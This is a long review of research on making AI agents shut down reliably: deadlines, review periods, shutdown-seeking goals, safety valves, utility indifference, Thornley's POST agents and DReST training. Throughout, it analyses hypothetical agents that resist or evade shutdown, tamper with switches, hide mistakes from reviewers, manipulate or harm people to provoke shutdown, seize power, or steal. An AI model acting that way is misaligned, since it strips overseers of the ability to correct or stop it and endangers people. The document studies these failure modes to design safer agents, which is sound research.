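An agent whose utility depends only on what happens before Friday has no reason to plant trees that bear fruit in five years. The designer could reward it for healthy seedlings instead, but the seedlings would only need to look healthy until Friday. To get lasting work from such an agent, the designer has to reward something that can be measured before the deadline and reliably predicts the later benefit. For a tower block, that would mean inspecting the foundations well enough to catch faults that won't show for years. Finding such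 a measure involves much of the same difficulty as specifying what people want.

A later deadline would leave time for longer projects, such as protecting the world from dangerous AI, which might take years. But davidad argues that any combination of time and abilities sufficient to save the world would also be sufficient to take control of it. Taking control would probably be the better plan for the agent, since it could then pursue its reward without interference until the deadline. If the designer had specified the reward incorrectly, the agent would impose that error until then, and people might not be able to repair the damage afterwards.

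### Short periods with review

A long project can be divided into short periods. The agent runs for a fixed time, then pauses while people decide whether to run it again and for how long. They can shorten the periods as agents become more dangerous. Tyler likewise recommends that operators regularly switch a machine off to inspect it. In AI researcher Eric Drexler's Open Agency Model, people stay involved throughout and assign AI systems tasks bounded in time and budget.

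*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by davidad, proposes a more elaborate version. AI systems help people build a mathematical model of the world and state what they want from it. Other systems search for a policy that does well by those standards. Before anyone deploys the policy, the people affected receive reports on what it would do and what would happen without it, and they decide whether to deploy it by some collective procedure, such as a weighted vote. The deployed policy plans at a high level and hands detailed work to agents with very short time horizons.

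The high-level policy might have a time bound of several decades, which is long enough to seize power. To make that safe, davidad relies on both the deadline and a mathematical proof that the policy avoids certain harms in the model. He has since marked the draft as largely outdated. He also considered high-level agents that would run for only a few days before human operators decide whether to redeploy them.

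Review works only if each agent's utility depends only on its own period. Suppose the reviewers are 50% likely to renew an agent's run, and hiding a mistake would raise this to 60%. If the agent could score 10 points in the next period and its utility includes them, hiding the mistake raises its expected utility by 1 point. If its utility covers only the current period, renewal adds nothing to it. A designer who puts two ten-step goals end to end in one utility function has built a twenty-step agent, which has a reason to spend step 10 preparing for step 11. Training must also not credit an agent with rewards from later periods.

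Shorter periods also give an agent more chances to fail to stop. A day has 144 ten-minute periods. With $C = 100$, the guarantee allows each period up to a 1% chance of ending late, which is an average of up to 1.44 late stops a day. To keep the average to one late stop in a hundred days, the designer would need $C = 14{,}400$. A one-in-14,400 doubt about the off switch would then matter to the agent as much as its whole task.

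Reviewers also need time. If a careful review takes an hour, an agent that works in ten-minute periods is idle for six-sevenths of the day. Owners want to keep useful machines running, as Tyler noted, so they would resist long reviews, and competition between them would add to the pressure. ARIA has already moved its programme away from using a gatekeeper system to vet an AI's actions before they take effect, because timely international agreement on this form of outside checking has become less likely.

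## Agents whose goal is to be shut down

The shutdown timer makes being off the agent's best option once its deadline has passed. A designer could instead make being off the best option from the start, but require the agent to do useful work before it can shut down. The advantage is that an agent with this goal has no reason to resist being switched off.

### When every reward is negative

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gave this goal a mathematical form by defining what it means for an agent to die. In the paper's model, the agent acts and the environment returns a percept, which is an observation together with a reward. The agent then chooses its next action based on the whole history up to that percept. If no percept arrives, the agent can't act again, and this counts as death.

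The probabilities of the possible percepts would normally add up to 1. Martin and colleagues let them add up to less, and treat the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. If $\nu(e \mid h, a)$ is the probability of percept $e$ after history $h$ and action $a$, the probability of death is

$$L(h,a) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid h,a)$$

For example, an action that leads to one percept with probability 0.6 and to another with probability 0.3 has a 10% chance of killing the agent.

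A more familiar definition of death is a state the agent can never leave, where it receives the same percept forever with a reward of 0. Martin and colleagues prove that every policy has the same value under both definitions. Percepts that never arrive add nothing to the total reward, so death has a value of 0 even if nobody set that value explicitly.

Whether 0 is a good score depends on the other rewards. Suppose the gold miner can either dig every day, for a reward of 0.7 a day, or switch itself off permanently. The value of an option is the weighted average of its future rewards.

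| Rewards | Value of digging | Value of being off | What the miner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | 0.7 | 0 | Digs |
| With 1 subtracted from each | −0.3 | 0 | Switches itself off |

Subtracting the same amount from every reward usually doesn't change an agent's choice, because it lowers all the options equally. Here it reverses the choice, because the value of being off stays at 0. If the designer added an explicit off state and lowered its reward to −1 when lowering the others, the miner would go back to digging.

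The general result applies to an agent that knows its environment and has at least one option with nonzero value. If no reward is negative, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it. If every reward is negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

A miner with negative rewards is still useful as long as it can't reach its off switch. It prefers a good day's digging, with a reward of −0.3, to a bad one at −0.8, so it digs as well as it can. Martin and colleagues suggest using this kind of agent as a tripwire, because it would end itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. Other tripwires require the designer to state a condition that the agent must not violate, and a clever agent might get around it. This agent would not want to get around its tripwire, but Martin and colleagues warn that it would itself be a safety risk, and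 that giving it a reasonably safe way to end itself is a significant design challenge.

### Shutdown as payment

The philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, turn the idea into a way of getting work done. Their proposal rests on four premises:

1. The agent has one final goal, which is to be shut down.
2. Something in its surroundings or its own design keeps it from shutting itself down.
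3. People remove this barrier once the agent has completed enough of the tasks they set.
4. If the agent develops a dangerous ability, that ability will also get it past the barrier.

An agent whose goal is to be shut down should do its assigned job if it has no dangerous abilities, because the job is then its best route to shutdown. If it acquires a dangerous ability, it should use that ability to shut itself down. Suppose the agent expects a 95% chance of being shut down if it finishes the job, and a 20% chance of forcing its way past the barrier that stops it from shutting itself down. If it can try only one of these, it does the job. It would switch to forcing the barrier if its chance of success there rose above 95%.

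Goldstein and Robinson claim three safety benefits. They argue that shutdown is much easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. A designer could define shutdown as the agent's use of computing power falling below some level, and train the agent by rewarding it whenever it presses an off button. The same goal would work for any task. They acknowledge that the agent might come to value the button itself and disconnect it, so that it could press the button and stay on. They suggest that negative rewards of the kind Martin and colleagues studied might prevent this.

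It might also be easy to check that the agent has this goal. Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026), a blog post that makes much the same proposal, recommends giving the agent a chance to shut itself down and seeing whether it does. If shutdown were permanent, an agent that wanted to keep running would have to give that up to pass the test. But the operators have to restart the agent, or a copy of it, before they can use it, and an agent that foresees this could shut down in the test and still expect to run later.

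The second claimed benefit is that the agent won't keep securing its goal after reaching it, unlike the broomstick that pours water into a full cauldron, because an agent that has shut down can't do anything more. Goldstein and Robinson add that the agent can't wrongly believe it has succeeded, since anything that is thinking can tell that it still exists. This removes the need to check afterwards, but the agent may still doubt beforehand whether an attempt will work, and it could act on that doubt while it is still running.

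The last benefit is that the goal acts as a tripwire. A released system that developed dangerous abilities would shut itself down, so people wouldn't have to watch it constantly. One objection is that the barrier gives the agent a reason to acquire those abilities. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the abilities help with almost any goal, so other agents would have as much reason to acquire them, and this agent would use them only to shut down.

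In an earlier draft, posted in 2023, Goldstein and Robinson tried to remove even that incentive by changing the goal to "shut down if you can". An agent meets this goal either by shutting down or by never gaining the ability to. But an agent without the ability has already met its goal, so the promise of shutdown gives it no reason to work.

Rewarding the agent with shutdown also leaves the usual problem of getting it to do the work properly. The agent has to satisfy whoever controls the barrier to shutdown, and it gains nothing from doing the job well if a poor job that looks finished will satisfy them too.

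### A valve that opens as ability rises

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer puts less weight on rewarding the agent for its work. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, he considers an agent whose primary goal is to be shut down and whose secondary goal is to do useful work, and compares this design to a valve that opens when the pressure in a boiler gets too high. The agent works inside a deliberately weak barrier, with an off switch just beyond it and a much stronger barrier further out. Any ability that would worry the designers should let the agent reach the switch quickly, before it can do anything worse.

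Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for this to work. Describe an AI by a list of scores, one for each ability. For every list that would make an AI dangerous, there must be a list with lower scores throughout such that

- any AI with at least the lower scores can reach the off switch,
- developers test an AI whose scores lie between the two lists before they try anything stronger,
- that AI shuts itself down at once, and
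- the developers then stop building stronger AI.

If all this holds, nobody ever builds a dangerous AI, because the developers would have met one of the in-between systems first and stopped.

Suppose an AI that scores 8 for hacking and 2 for persuasion is dangerous. An exit that opens at 5 and 1 would stop it before it reached those scores. But an AI that scores 2 and 8 might also be dangerous, and that exit would never open for it because its hacking score is too low. The designers therefore need an exit for each kind of ability they fear. They also need progress to be gradual. If one model scores 4 for hacking and the next scores 8, the developers never test a model in between, which would have given them a warning.

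Conitzer considers these assumptions strong and warns that the design could create false confidence. The valve might still stop some dangerous systems by luck, if another ability happens to give them a way to shut down first. Developers can also combine it with other safety methods and choose the secondary goal as carefully as if there were no valve.

The agent might waste time looking for a way past the barrier. If a failed attempt carries no penalty, it will try this before it does any work. Conitzer thinks designers can set up the task so that, after a short search, the agent does better to give up and work, at least for a long time.

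Making shutdown the "primary" goal also takes some care when the agent's work earns rewards. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies an agent that must pass through an intermediate state to reach its goal. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100, but the agent can reach it only about once in 1,000 steps, an average of 0.1 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, the agent gets more reward by staying there forever. Similarly, an agent that earns 1 point per job and 100 points for shutting down would stay on if it expected to complete more than 100 further jobs. Negative rewards for work avoid this, because the agent would score higher by being off, however well it works.

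### Being shut down for bad behaviour

People normally switch off a machine that misbehaves, which gives an agent that wants to be shut down a reason to misbehave. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Corrigibility* (2015) that such an agent might deliberately cause harm to make its programmers press the shutdown button.

In their model, the agent gets a utility of $c$ if someone presses the button, and otherwise a utility that depends on its work. Let $v$ be the value of working normally, and let $p$ be the probability that someone then presses the button. A manipulative action raises this probability to $p'$ but lowers the value of the work by $\chi$. The agent prefers to manipulate if

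$$c > v + \frac{(1-p')\,\chi}{p'-p}$$

If the work is worth 10, and manipulation lowers that by 2 but raises the chance of shutdown from 10% to 90%, then the agent manipulates whenever shutdown is worth more than 10.25. Conitzer's design is meant to make shutdown worth more than any amount of work, so the agent would manipulate in this case. To prevent that, the designer has to rely on the agent having an easier way to reach the off switch.

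A commenter on Goldstein and Robinson's draft explains why this is worse than ordinary extortion. An AI that threatens people to get money for a staple factory risks being switched off, which would end its staple-making. An AI that wants to be shut down doesn't face that risk, because people's natural defence is to do what it demands and switch it off. It also has little reason to stop at threats, since actual harm may get it switched off sooner. The harder its assigned task, the more likely that causing a disaster would be an easier way to get shut down.

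In the draft, Goldstein and Robinson answered that successful manipulation leads only to the agent's shutdown, after which people can start again with another agent. This overlooks whatever the agent did to persuade them. In the published version, they take the problem more seriously and treat it as a matter of getting the barrier right. If an agent that is supposed to draw cute animals draws disturbing ones to get itself switched off, its designers learn from this and can adjust the next version.

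One suggested adjustment is a slow shutdown, in which people cut a misbehaving agent's computing power until it is almost off and can no longer hasten its shutdown. Suppose the agent loses one point for every day it is on. Honest work would get it shut down in ten days, and causing trouble would get it shut down in one. If people respond to trouble by holding the agent just short of shutdown for another thirty days, it loses 31 points by causing trouble and only 10 by working honestly.

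This seems to work well against harm that ends when the agent loses its power to act. It works less well if the agent has arranged for the harm to continue until the agent is completely off. The operators would then have a strong reason to cut the thirty days short, and the agent could predict that they would.

The draft also proposed two kinds of shutdown, a "happy" one that the agent wants and a "sad" one that it wants to avoid, so that people could threaten a misbehaving agent with the sad one. But the agent would then have a reason to disable the button for the sad shutdown, which is the kind of resistance the design was supposed to remove. Another commenter suggested that people commit to switching the agent off as soon as it makes a plausible threat. This would prevent the threatened harm, but it would also make threats the agent's surest way to reach its goal, and people would get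 hardly any work out of the agent.

### Making sure of the end

An agent that can reach its off switch might still delay using it. Suppose it has one attempt, with a 99% chance of success, and a year of preparation would raise this to 99.9%. If it cares only about whether it is ever shut down, it will prepare for the year. If shutdown is worth 1 and each day of delay subtracts 0.001, the extra 0.009 justifies at most nine days of preparation. Conitzer would therefore make speed part of the goal, and negative rewards have the same effect. But an agent that values speed will use the fastest means of shutting down, however much damage it does, so the off switch has to be the fastest means as well as the most reliable.

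The preparation could include taking power away from people so that they can't interfere if the first attempt fails. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people might block an agent that tried this, so a reasonable attempt at shutdown would be more reliable. They add that people who noticed what the agent was doing could let it shut down. The first reply is convincing for an agent that isn't much stronger than the people around it. If the second is right, the agent could also achieve its goal by frightening people into letting it shut down.

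An agent could also destroy a great deal to shut itself down. Conitzer notes that if the goal is simply to be shut down, blowing up the world would achieve it. If the goal is to press the button, the agent may find a way to press it and keep running, perhaps to press it again many times. A goal of pressing the button and thereby shutting down rules out both outcomes. Goldstein and Robinson mention the possibility that an agent regards every copy or similar version as part of itself, and tries to destroy the whole world to be certain that all of them are off.

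A simple, reliable switch should make such measures pointless, provided that the agent trusts it. But an agent can only ever see its off switch fail, because it is no longer running if the switch works. Suppose it starts out thinking there is an equal chance that the switch works half the time and that it never works. After five failed attempts, it puts the chance that the switch ever works at only 3%. Martin and colleagues show a similar effect in AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment. AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the course it actually follows falls towards zero, whatever the true chance is, though it can still believe that some action it has never tried would kill it. An agent of this kind that wanted to be off would therefore come to doubt the methods it had tried and turn to others, which could be more drastic. This is mainly a danger when the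 switch is broken, because a switch that works half the time has a 97% chance of shutting the agent down within five attempts.

*Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, a forum post, independently proposed a similar design and is named after a cartoon character who exists to do one job and then vanish. One danger it lists is that the agent kills its operators so that nobody can restart it after it shuts down. Commenters add that it could leave another agent behind to prevent a restart.

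Goldstein and Robinson distinguish between temporary and permanent shutdown. An agent that wants only a temporary shutdown might set up defences to protect itself while it is off, but they think an agent that wants a permanent shutdown may have less reason to do so. That seems doubtful if people often restart these agents. If people restart 30% of them, for example, an agent that wants to be off permanently has only a 70% chance of success after pressing the button, and would gain a lot by making a restart impossible. A better goal would count only whether the present run ends, so that a restart would not affect the agent's score.

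Restarts are tempting for the operators as well. Goldstein and Robinson see the chance to try again as a strength of their proposal. Conitzer worries that developers will respond to each shutdown by making the next shutdown harder. Unless they first study what happened and find good reason to continue, they are only raising the level of ability at which the agent shuts down, and competitors may push each other to keep raising it.

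An agent might also refuse the bargain. One commenter on the *Meeseeks* post argues that an agent that doesn't want to exist should treat the arrangement as a threat and refuse to work, because people who could predict its refusal would have no reason to run it. The post's author replies that an agent capable of this reasoning should be shutting itself down anyway, and suggests that designers might make it value having been created. The commenter sees a better case for using such agents only to warn developers that a system has become too capable to be safe, but doubts that even this would work. Another commenter objects on moral grounds to creating a mind that wishes not to exist, and the author accepts that such an agent could suffer if it has experiences.

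### An ending at an unknown hour

An agent may also shut itself down when people need it. Conitzer imagines a powerful system that fails to find a way out for so long that people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival, and then works out how to reach the switch. To make this less likely, Conitzer would use exits that an agent either finds immediately or never finds. People could also fall back on an older, less capable system. But if the newer one got out because of a widely reported discovery, the older one might be able to use it too.

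With a timer, the owners would at least know when the agent was due to shut down. The timer and the shutdown goal create much the same incentive. After the deadline, an agent with a timer gets 0 for being off and a penalty for being on, which is the pattern of rewards that makes the agents in Martin and colleagues' theorem end themselves. Unlike an agent whose goal is to be shut down, it can get reward by working until the deadline.

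| Design | What ends the run | Could the agent resist an early shutdown? | Could it provoke one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown timer | The deadline | Yes, to finish its work | It has no general reason to |
| Shutdown as payment | People accept the work | No | Yes |
| Safety valve | The agent's ability passes a certain level | No | Yes |

If a designer adds a fixed deadline to Goldstein and Robinson's arrangement, so that people will shut the agent down on Friday whatever happens, the agent no longer needs to work for its shutdown. Offering to end the run earlier if the job is done would give it a reason to work, but also to rush. Conitzer's version with a secondary goal combines more easily with a deadline, because an agent that can't get itself shut down before Friday still prefers to spend the time on useful work.

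## Having no preference about when shutdown comes

A shutdown timer and a shutdown goal both give the agent a reason to be off. A designer could instead have something outside the agent stop it, such as a clock that sends a shutdown signal at midnight on Friday, and build an agent that has no preference about when the signal comes. This agent would never switch itself off, because it gains nothing by being off. It would have no reason to disable the clock either, so the signal could still shut it down.

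Most of the research concerns a shutdown button that a person presses, but much the same problem arises if a timer triggers the shutdown. Besides Thornley's requirements for an agent with such a button, Soares and colleagues require that any agents it builds also obey the button. In 2015 they knew of no design that met all these requirements.

### Compensation for being off

Stuart Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, pays the agent on shutdown whatever utility it would have expected had it continued. Tyler's advice to keep the utility of being off equal to the expected utility of staying on is much the same idea. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent has a normal utility function $U_N$ and a second one, $U_S$, that rewards switching off. Its overall utility is

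$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if no signal comes}\\ U_S+f(a) & \text{if the signal comes}\end{cases}$$

where $a$ is what the agent does beforehand and $f(a)$ is the compensation:

$$f(a)=E[U_N\mid \text{no signal},a]-E[U_S\mid \text{signal},a]$$

The gold miner that tampered with its plug for a 1% chance of staying on has 100 tonnes, expects another 1,000 if it keeps running, and would lose 5 tonnes of output by tampering. Let $U_S$ be 1 for switching off and 0 for carrying on. If the miner leaves the plug alone, the compensation is 1,100 − 1 = 1,099, so it expects 1,100 whether or not the signal comes. If it tampers, it expects 1,095 either way. It therefore leaves the plug alone, even if tampering were certain to work. When the signal comes, the compensation is already fixed, so switching off scores 1,100 and carrying on scores 1,099.

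Soares and colleagues prove that before the signal, this agent acts exactly like one that believes the signal will never come. This is a problem when the signal comes from a clock. On Thursday, the miner might start a shaft that won't produce gold until next month, even though the clock will almost certainly stop it on Friday.

The agent also has no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working. Suppose it writes software for digging machines, and adding a routine that halts them on the shutdown signal would take time worth 0.1 tonnes. Setting $U_S$ to minus a million if the machines keep running would not help, because the compensation would also rise by a million and the agent would still save 0.1 tonnes by leaving the routine out. Armstrong's own version avoids this fault, according to Soares and colleagues, but its agents still act as if they had false beliefs and so take bad gambles.

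Another fault is that the agent can gain by having itself shut down after bad luck. Suppose an agent will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected utility when the button is unpressed is 10, and the compensation raises its utility after tails to 10 as well. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". An agent that can't reach its own button might commit to doing damage after bad luck so that people press it.

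*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small gain can undo the scheme. In its games, an agent tries to learn from people's instructions what they value, but there is a 10% chance that its reward function contains a sign error. In half of those cases, the agent values an outcome at 54 when it is really worth −50. The agent obeys any shutdown instruction it receives at the button, and gets as much reward for shutting down there as for carrying on. If avoiding the button would slightly lower its reward, the agent goes to the button, where people can stop it. If avoiding the button would slightly raise its reward, perhaps because the agent can reuse the button's parts, a faulty agent avoids it. The operators then have no strategy with a positive expected result.

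So a gold-mining agent might dismantle its clock because the contacts contain a gram of gold. Carey considers basing the compensation on what the agent would get by avoiding shutdown altogether, but an agent kept exactly indifferent often has no preferred action. If it let people break the ties, it would have to ask them whenever its actions could change the chance of shutdown, so there would be little point in giving it autonomy.

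### Why ties are rare

Compensation has to produce an exact tie between being on and being off. Thornley has proved theorems that explain why an agent will seldom reach such a tie unaided. The first covers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make someone less likely to press it, or make them more likely to. It assumes six things about the agent:

- Its ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
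- If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.
- Shifting probability between equally good prospects makes no difference to it.
- It plans by predicting what it would choose later.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.

This agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it expects to do better with the button unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it expects to do better with the button pressed.

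According to a second theorem, an agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives the example of a short run and a long run that the agent ranks equally. Any improvement to either run makes the agent prefer that run. This argument assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, which roughly means that whenever it has no preference between two options, the slightest improvement to either one creates a preference.

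Thornley's third theorem is that the more patient an agent is, meaning the more it cares about later rewards, the more it will give up now to control the button. Suppose the miner produces a tonne of gold a day and multiplies the value of gold by a fraction $\gamma$ for each day it waits. All the gold from tomorrow onwards is then worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ tonnes today, and the miner would give up to that much to prevent a shutdown tonight.

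| $\gamma$ | Value today of a tonne in a week's time | What the miner would give up to stay on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.008 tonnes | 1 tonne |
| 0.9 | 0.48 tonnes | 9 tonnes |
| 0.99 | 0.93 tonnes | 99 tonnes |

The miner in the first row is fairly easy to stop, but it would hardly ever begin a job that takes a week.

### Preferences that depend on the request

Thorstad accepts the first theorem but doubts that it describes agents that people have asked to stop. An agent might prefer to stay on but prefer to be off once someone asks, just as his dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. A request is evidence that carrying on would do harm, so it can change what the agent expects. An agent that respects people's wishes would also care whether it had tampered with the button after a request, which violates the sixth assumption. Thornley argues that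 an aversion to such tampering would be hard to train. Thorstad answers that designers need to train it specially only if their agents would otherwise cause catastrophes and ignore pleas to stop, and nobody has shown that they would.

Thorstad's point about evidence is weaker when shutdown is scheduled, because a signal that comes every Friday gives the agent no evidence about whether its work is going wrong. Carey's games also give reason for caution, since an agent with a sign error will ignore a shutdown instruction unless the designer has hard-coded obedience to it. The point about respect still holds, provided that training has produced an agent with that respect.

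Thorstad makes a related objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assume that training settles only what an agent does in situations it has met, and that every reward function consistent with the training is equally likely. If one of these functions favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives an equally likely function that favours staying on, provided the agent is patient enough. With many such states, shutdown becomes improbable. Thorstad replies that trained systems learn general features of situations, so one that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake. If he is right, that also helps Thornley, whose proposal needs what agents learn from simple choices in training to carry over to harder ones.

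In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) formalise the idea of a preference that depends on the request. They first assume that a person's preferences about shutdown and about the task are independent, so that the agent's utility is the sum of a task part and a shutdown part. Under this assumption they reproduce Thornley's results. They avoid these results by letting the shutdown part depend on the instruction, so that being off is better after "shut down" and being on is better after "don't shut down".

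No finite penalty can rule out disobedience, so Benavoli and colleagues give the instruction lexical priority. The agent compares options by how well they do the task only if they do equally well on the instruction. Such utilities are called non-Archimedean because no multiple of the smaller kind adds up to the larger.

If the agent's first priority is the probability of being off after the signal, two options will almost never tie exactly, and the agent would sacrifice its whole task to remove a one-in-a-billion doubt about whether its off switch works. This is equivalent to the shutdown timer with an infinite penalty. If the priority covers only acts of evasion, the agent avoids this problem, but somebody has to define evasion. Thornley notes that this is hard, because an agent that escapes shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, while one that escapes it by satisfying its user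 is not.

### A gap instead of a tie

Thornley's alternative drops the assumption of complete preferences. He would train agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life up to shutdown. Such an agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between any two of different lengths. Under his behavioural definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

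His everyday example is someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but who always picks mint with chips over plain mint. If this person were indifferent in the ordinary sense, pistachio would have the same utility as both kinds of mint. The two mints would then have equal utility, and the person wouldn't prefer the one with chips. The lack of preference is instead a gap, which a small improvement doesn't close, though a larger change might.

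A POST agent has no preference between shutting down earlier or later, however much one option improves. Suppose the gold miner can finish on Friday with 100 tonnes or on Saturday with 110. If it were indifferent between the two, one more gram on Saturday would make it prefer Saturday. A POST miner would still have no preference if the Saturday run produced a million tonnes, although it prefers a million tonnes on Saturday to 110 tonnes on Saturday.

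Thornley argues that this miner need not choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because outside training an agent never chooses between definite shutdown times. By Cromwell's rule, each of its options leaves some chance of shutdown at every possible time. The options are therefore lotteries over the same set of times, and the agent can have preferences between them.

Thornley compares the agent to a customer who gets free ice cream in a flavour chosen by spinning a wheel. If the customer has no preference among the flavours, it would be odd to bribe the seller to make one more likely. Thornley assumes that a competent agent likewise won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference among them. Together with a few consistency conditions, this assumption implies neutrality, which means that the agent never accepts a worse result at some shutdown times,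 with no better result at any other, to change how likely each time is.

For example, a misaligned agent wants paperclips and can either allow shutdown or spend a paperclip's worth of effort on resisting it.

| | Paperclips in a short run | Paperclips in a long run | Chance of a long run | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An expected utility maximiser resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because it compares the options one length at a time and finds that allowing shutdown is better whether the run is short or long. This holds whatever the agent wants, as long as it doesn't value resistance for its own sake and resisting uses up something it could have put towards its goal. Thornley thinks resisting almost always uses up something of this kind.

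The exceptions include accidents, such as an agent building a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button because the site is convenient. Several independent switches would deal with most of these accidents. A subtler exception is an agent that would see resisting shutdown and surviving as a sign that it is powerful, and so would expect to make more paperclips if that happened. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be an even better sign of power, so the agent would put little effort into resisting and would probably fail.

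### Planning for Friday

Neutrality alone doesn't tell an agent whether to invest. If one option pays a dollar today and another pays three dollars tomorrow, the first is better in a one-day run and the second in a two-day run. With further assumptions about how the agent compares lotteries, Thornley proves a stronger result that he calls Neutrality+. The agent picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

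$$\sum_l w_l\,u_l(a)$$

where $u_l(a)$ is the expected utility of the action if the run has length $l$, and $w_l$ is a fixed weight for that length. An expected utility maximiser would use the probability $P(l\mid a)$, which its own actions can change. A Neutrality+ agent knows that its actions can change the odds but leaves that out of its decisions. With equal weights, it chooses the three dollars, because 0 + 3 is more than 1 + 1.

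The designer can set the weights in training, so this agent is much better suited than a utility-indifferent one to a shutdown time set from outside. Suppose the miner can either dig at the surface or sink a shaft. Surface digging yields 10 tonnes by Friday or 200 by the end of next month, while the shaft yields nothing by Friday or 500 tonnes by the end of next month. If the designer gives Friday a weight of 0.99 and the later date 0.01, surface digging scores 9.9 + 2 = 11.9 and the shaft scores 0 + 5 = 5. The miner plans for a Friday shutdown and does nothing to hasten or delay it, whereas a utility-indifferent miner would sink the shaft.

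However, the clock should send a signal rather than just cut the power. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal so that a neutral robot will still look out for traffic. Suppose a robot expects the signal after four steps of work. If it crosses a busy road now, it has an even chance of collecting 4 points or being wrecked and getting nothing. If it waits one step, it collects 3 points for certain. The signal comes at the same time either way, so the robot compares an average of 2 points with 3 and waits. The robot would have reason to avoid a power cut without a signal, just as it has reason to avoid the cars.

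### Reckless agents and managed news

An agent that ignores the odds of its own shutdown will also ignore good reasons to avoid it. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent that makes money for its user can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. Either way, it will earn a further $100 if it keeps running. It has a 99% chance of doing so if it works honestly and a 1% chance if it steals, so honest work brings in $100 on average and theft $3. But theft brings in a dollar more than honest work if the agent is shut down, and also if it keeps running, so a neutral agent steals.

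Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. They could repeat this for each new kind of misbehaviour, so the neutrality is the only thing designers would have to get right the first time. This is a good answer for theft, but much less reassuring if the reckless act does its damage before anyone can shut the agent down.

Neutral agents can also manage the news. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent's last day brings $0 or $3, and people will probably stop it before that day if it is due to get the $3. The agent could build a robot in advance that blocks shutdown only in the $3 case. It would do so, because the robot raises its average takings in full-length runs from $2.50 to $3.33 and changes nothing in shorter ones. If the robot cost a dollar, an agent that weighs both lengths equally would not build it. The agent also would not pay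 to resist shutdown after seeing the coin. Thornley adds that a neutral agent won't spend anything on hiding such a robot, since discovery only leads to an earlier shutdown. Commitments that take few resources and happen to be hard to notice remain a risk, though he expects most of them to be commitments to shut down after disappointing news.

Some philosophers argue that others can exploit agents with gaps in their preferences, which might push such agents to fill the gaps. Thornley thinks these agents can protect themselves by making a plan and sticking to it.

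### Training with DReST

Ordinary training rewards an agent for finding the best action and repeating it, so it tends to produce a fixed choice of length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, use a different reward, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through a series of runs in environments that look identical. Its reward in run number $i$ is

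$$\lambda^{\,n-\frac{i-1}{k}}\times\frac{c}{m}$$

Here $c$ is the agent's score on the task and $m$ is the best possible score for a run of the length it chose, so the agent gets no extra reward for choosing a long run just because there is more to collect. The first factor discourages the agent from repeatedly choosing the same length. In it, $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1, $n$ counts the earlier runs of the same length, and $k$ is the number of lengths available.

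Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in its first run. In the second run, choosing the long one again multiplies its score by 0.95, and choosing the short one multiplies it by 1.05. Alternating would score best, but the agent can't remember what it chose before, so the best it can do is choose a length at random each time and do the task as well as that length allows.

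The 2025 experiments used simple agents that store a separate policy for each situation. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* and tested them in grids they had not seen in training. An agent moves around a grid collecting coins of different values until time runs out, and it can step on a button that delays the end.

Neutrality in these tests measures how random the choice of length is. It is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often. Usefulness is the average share of the maximum possible coin value that the agent collects, given the length of the run. After 100 million steps of training, agents with an ordinary reward scored 0 for neutrality and 0.67 or 0.64 for usefulness, depending on the training algorithm. DReST agents scored 0.75 or 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness with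 both algorithms. A neutrality of 0.75 means choosing one length about 78% of the time. The ordinary agents were more useful in the grids they had trained on, so the randomness may have helped the DReST agents by keeping them from memorising those grids.

Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness misses a high safety tax, meaning the performance lost by making an agent safe. Suppose a game lasts two steps, but the agent can extend it to five and collect a second coin. An ordinary agent extends the game every time, while a fully neutral one does so only half the time, however much the second coin is worth. Both get the maximum usefulness score. He compares neutral agents to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes.

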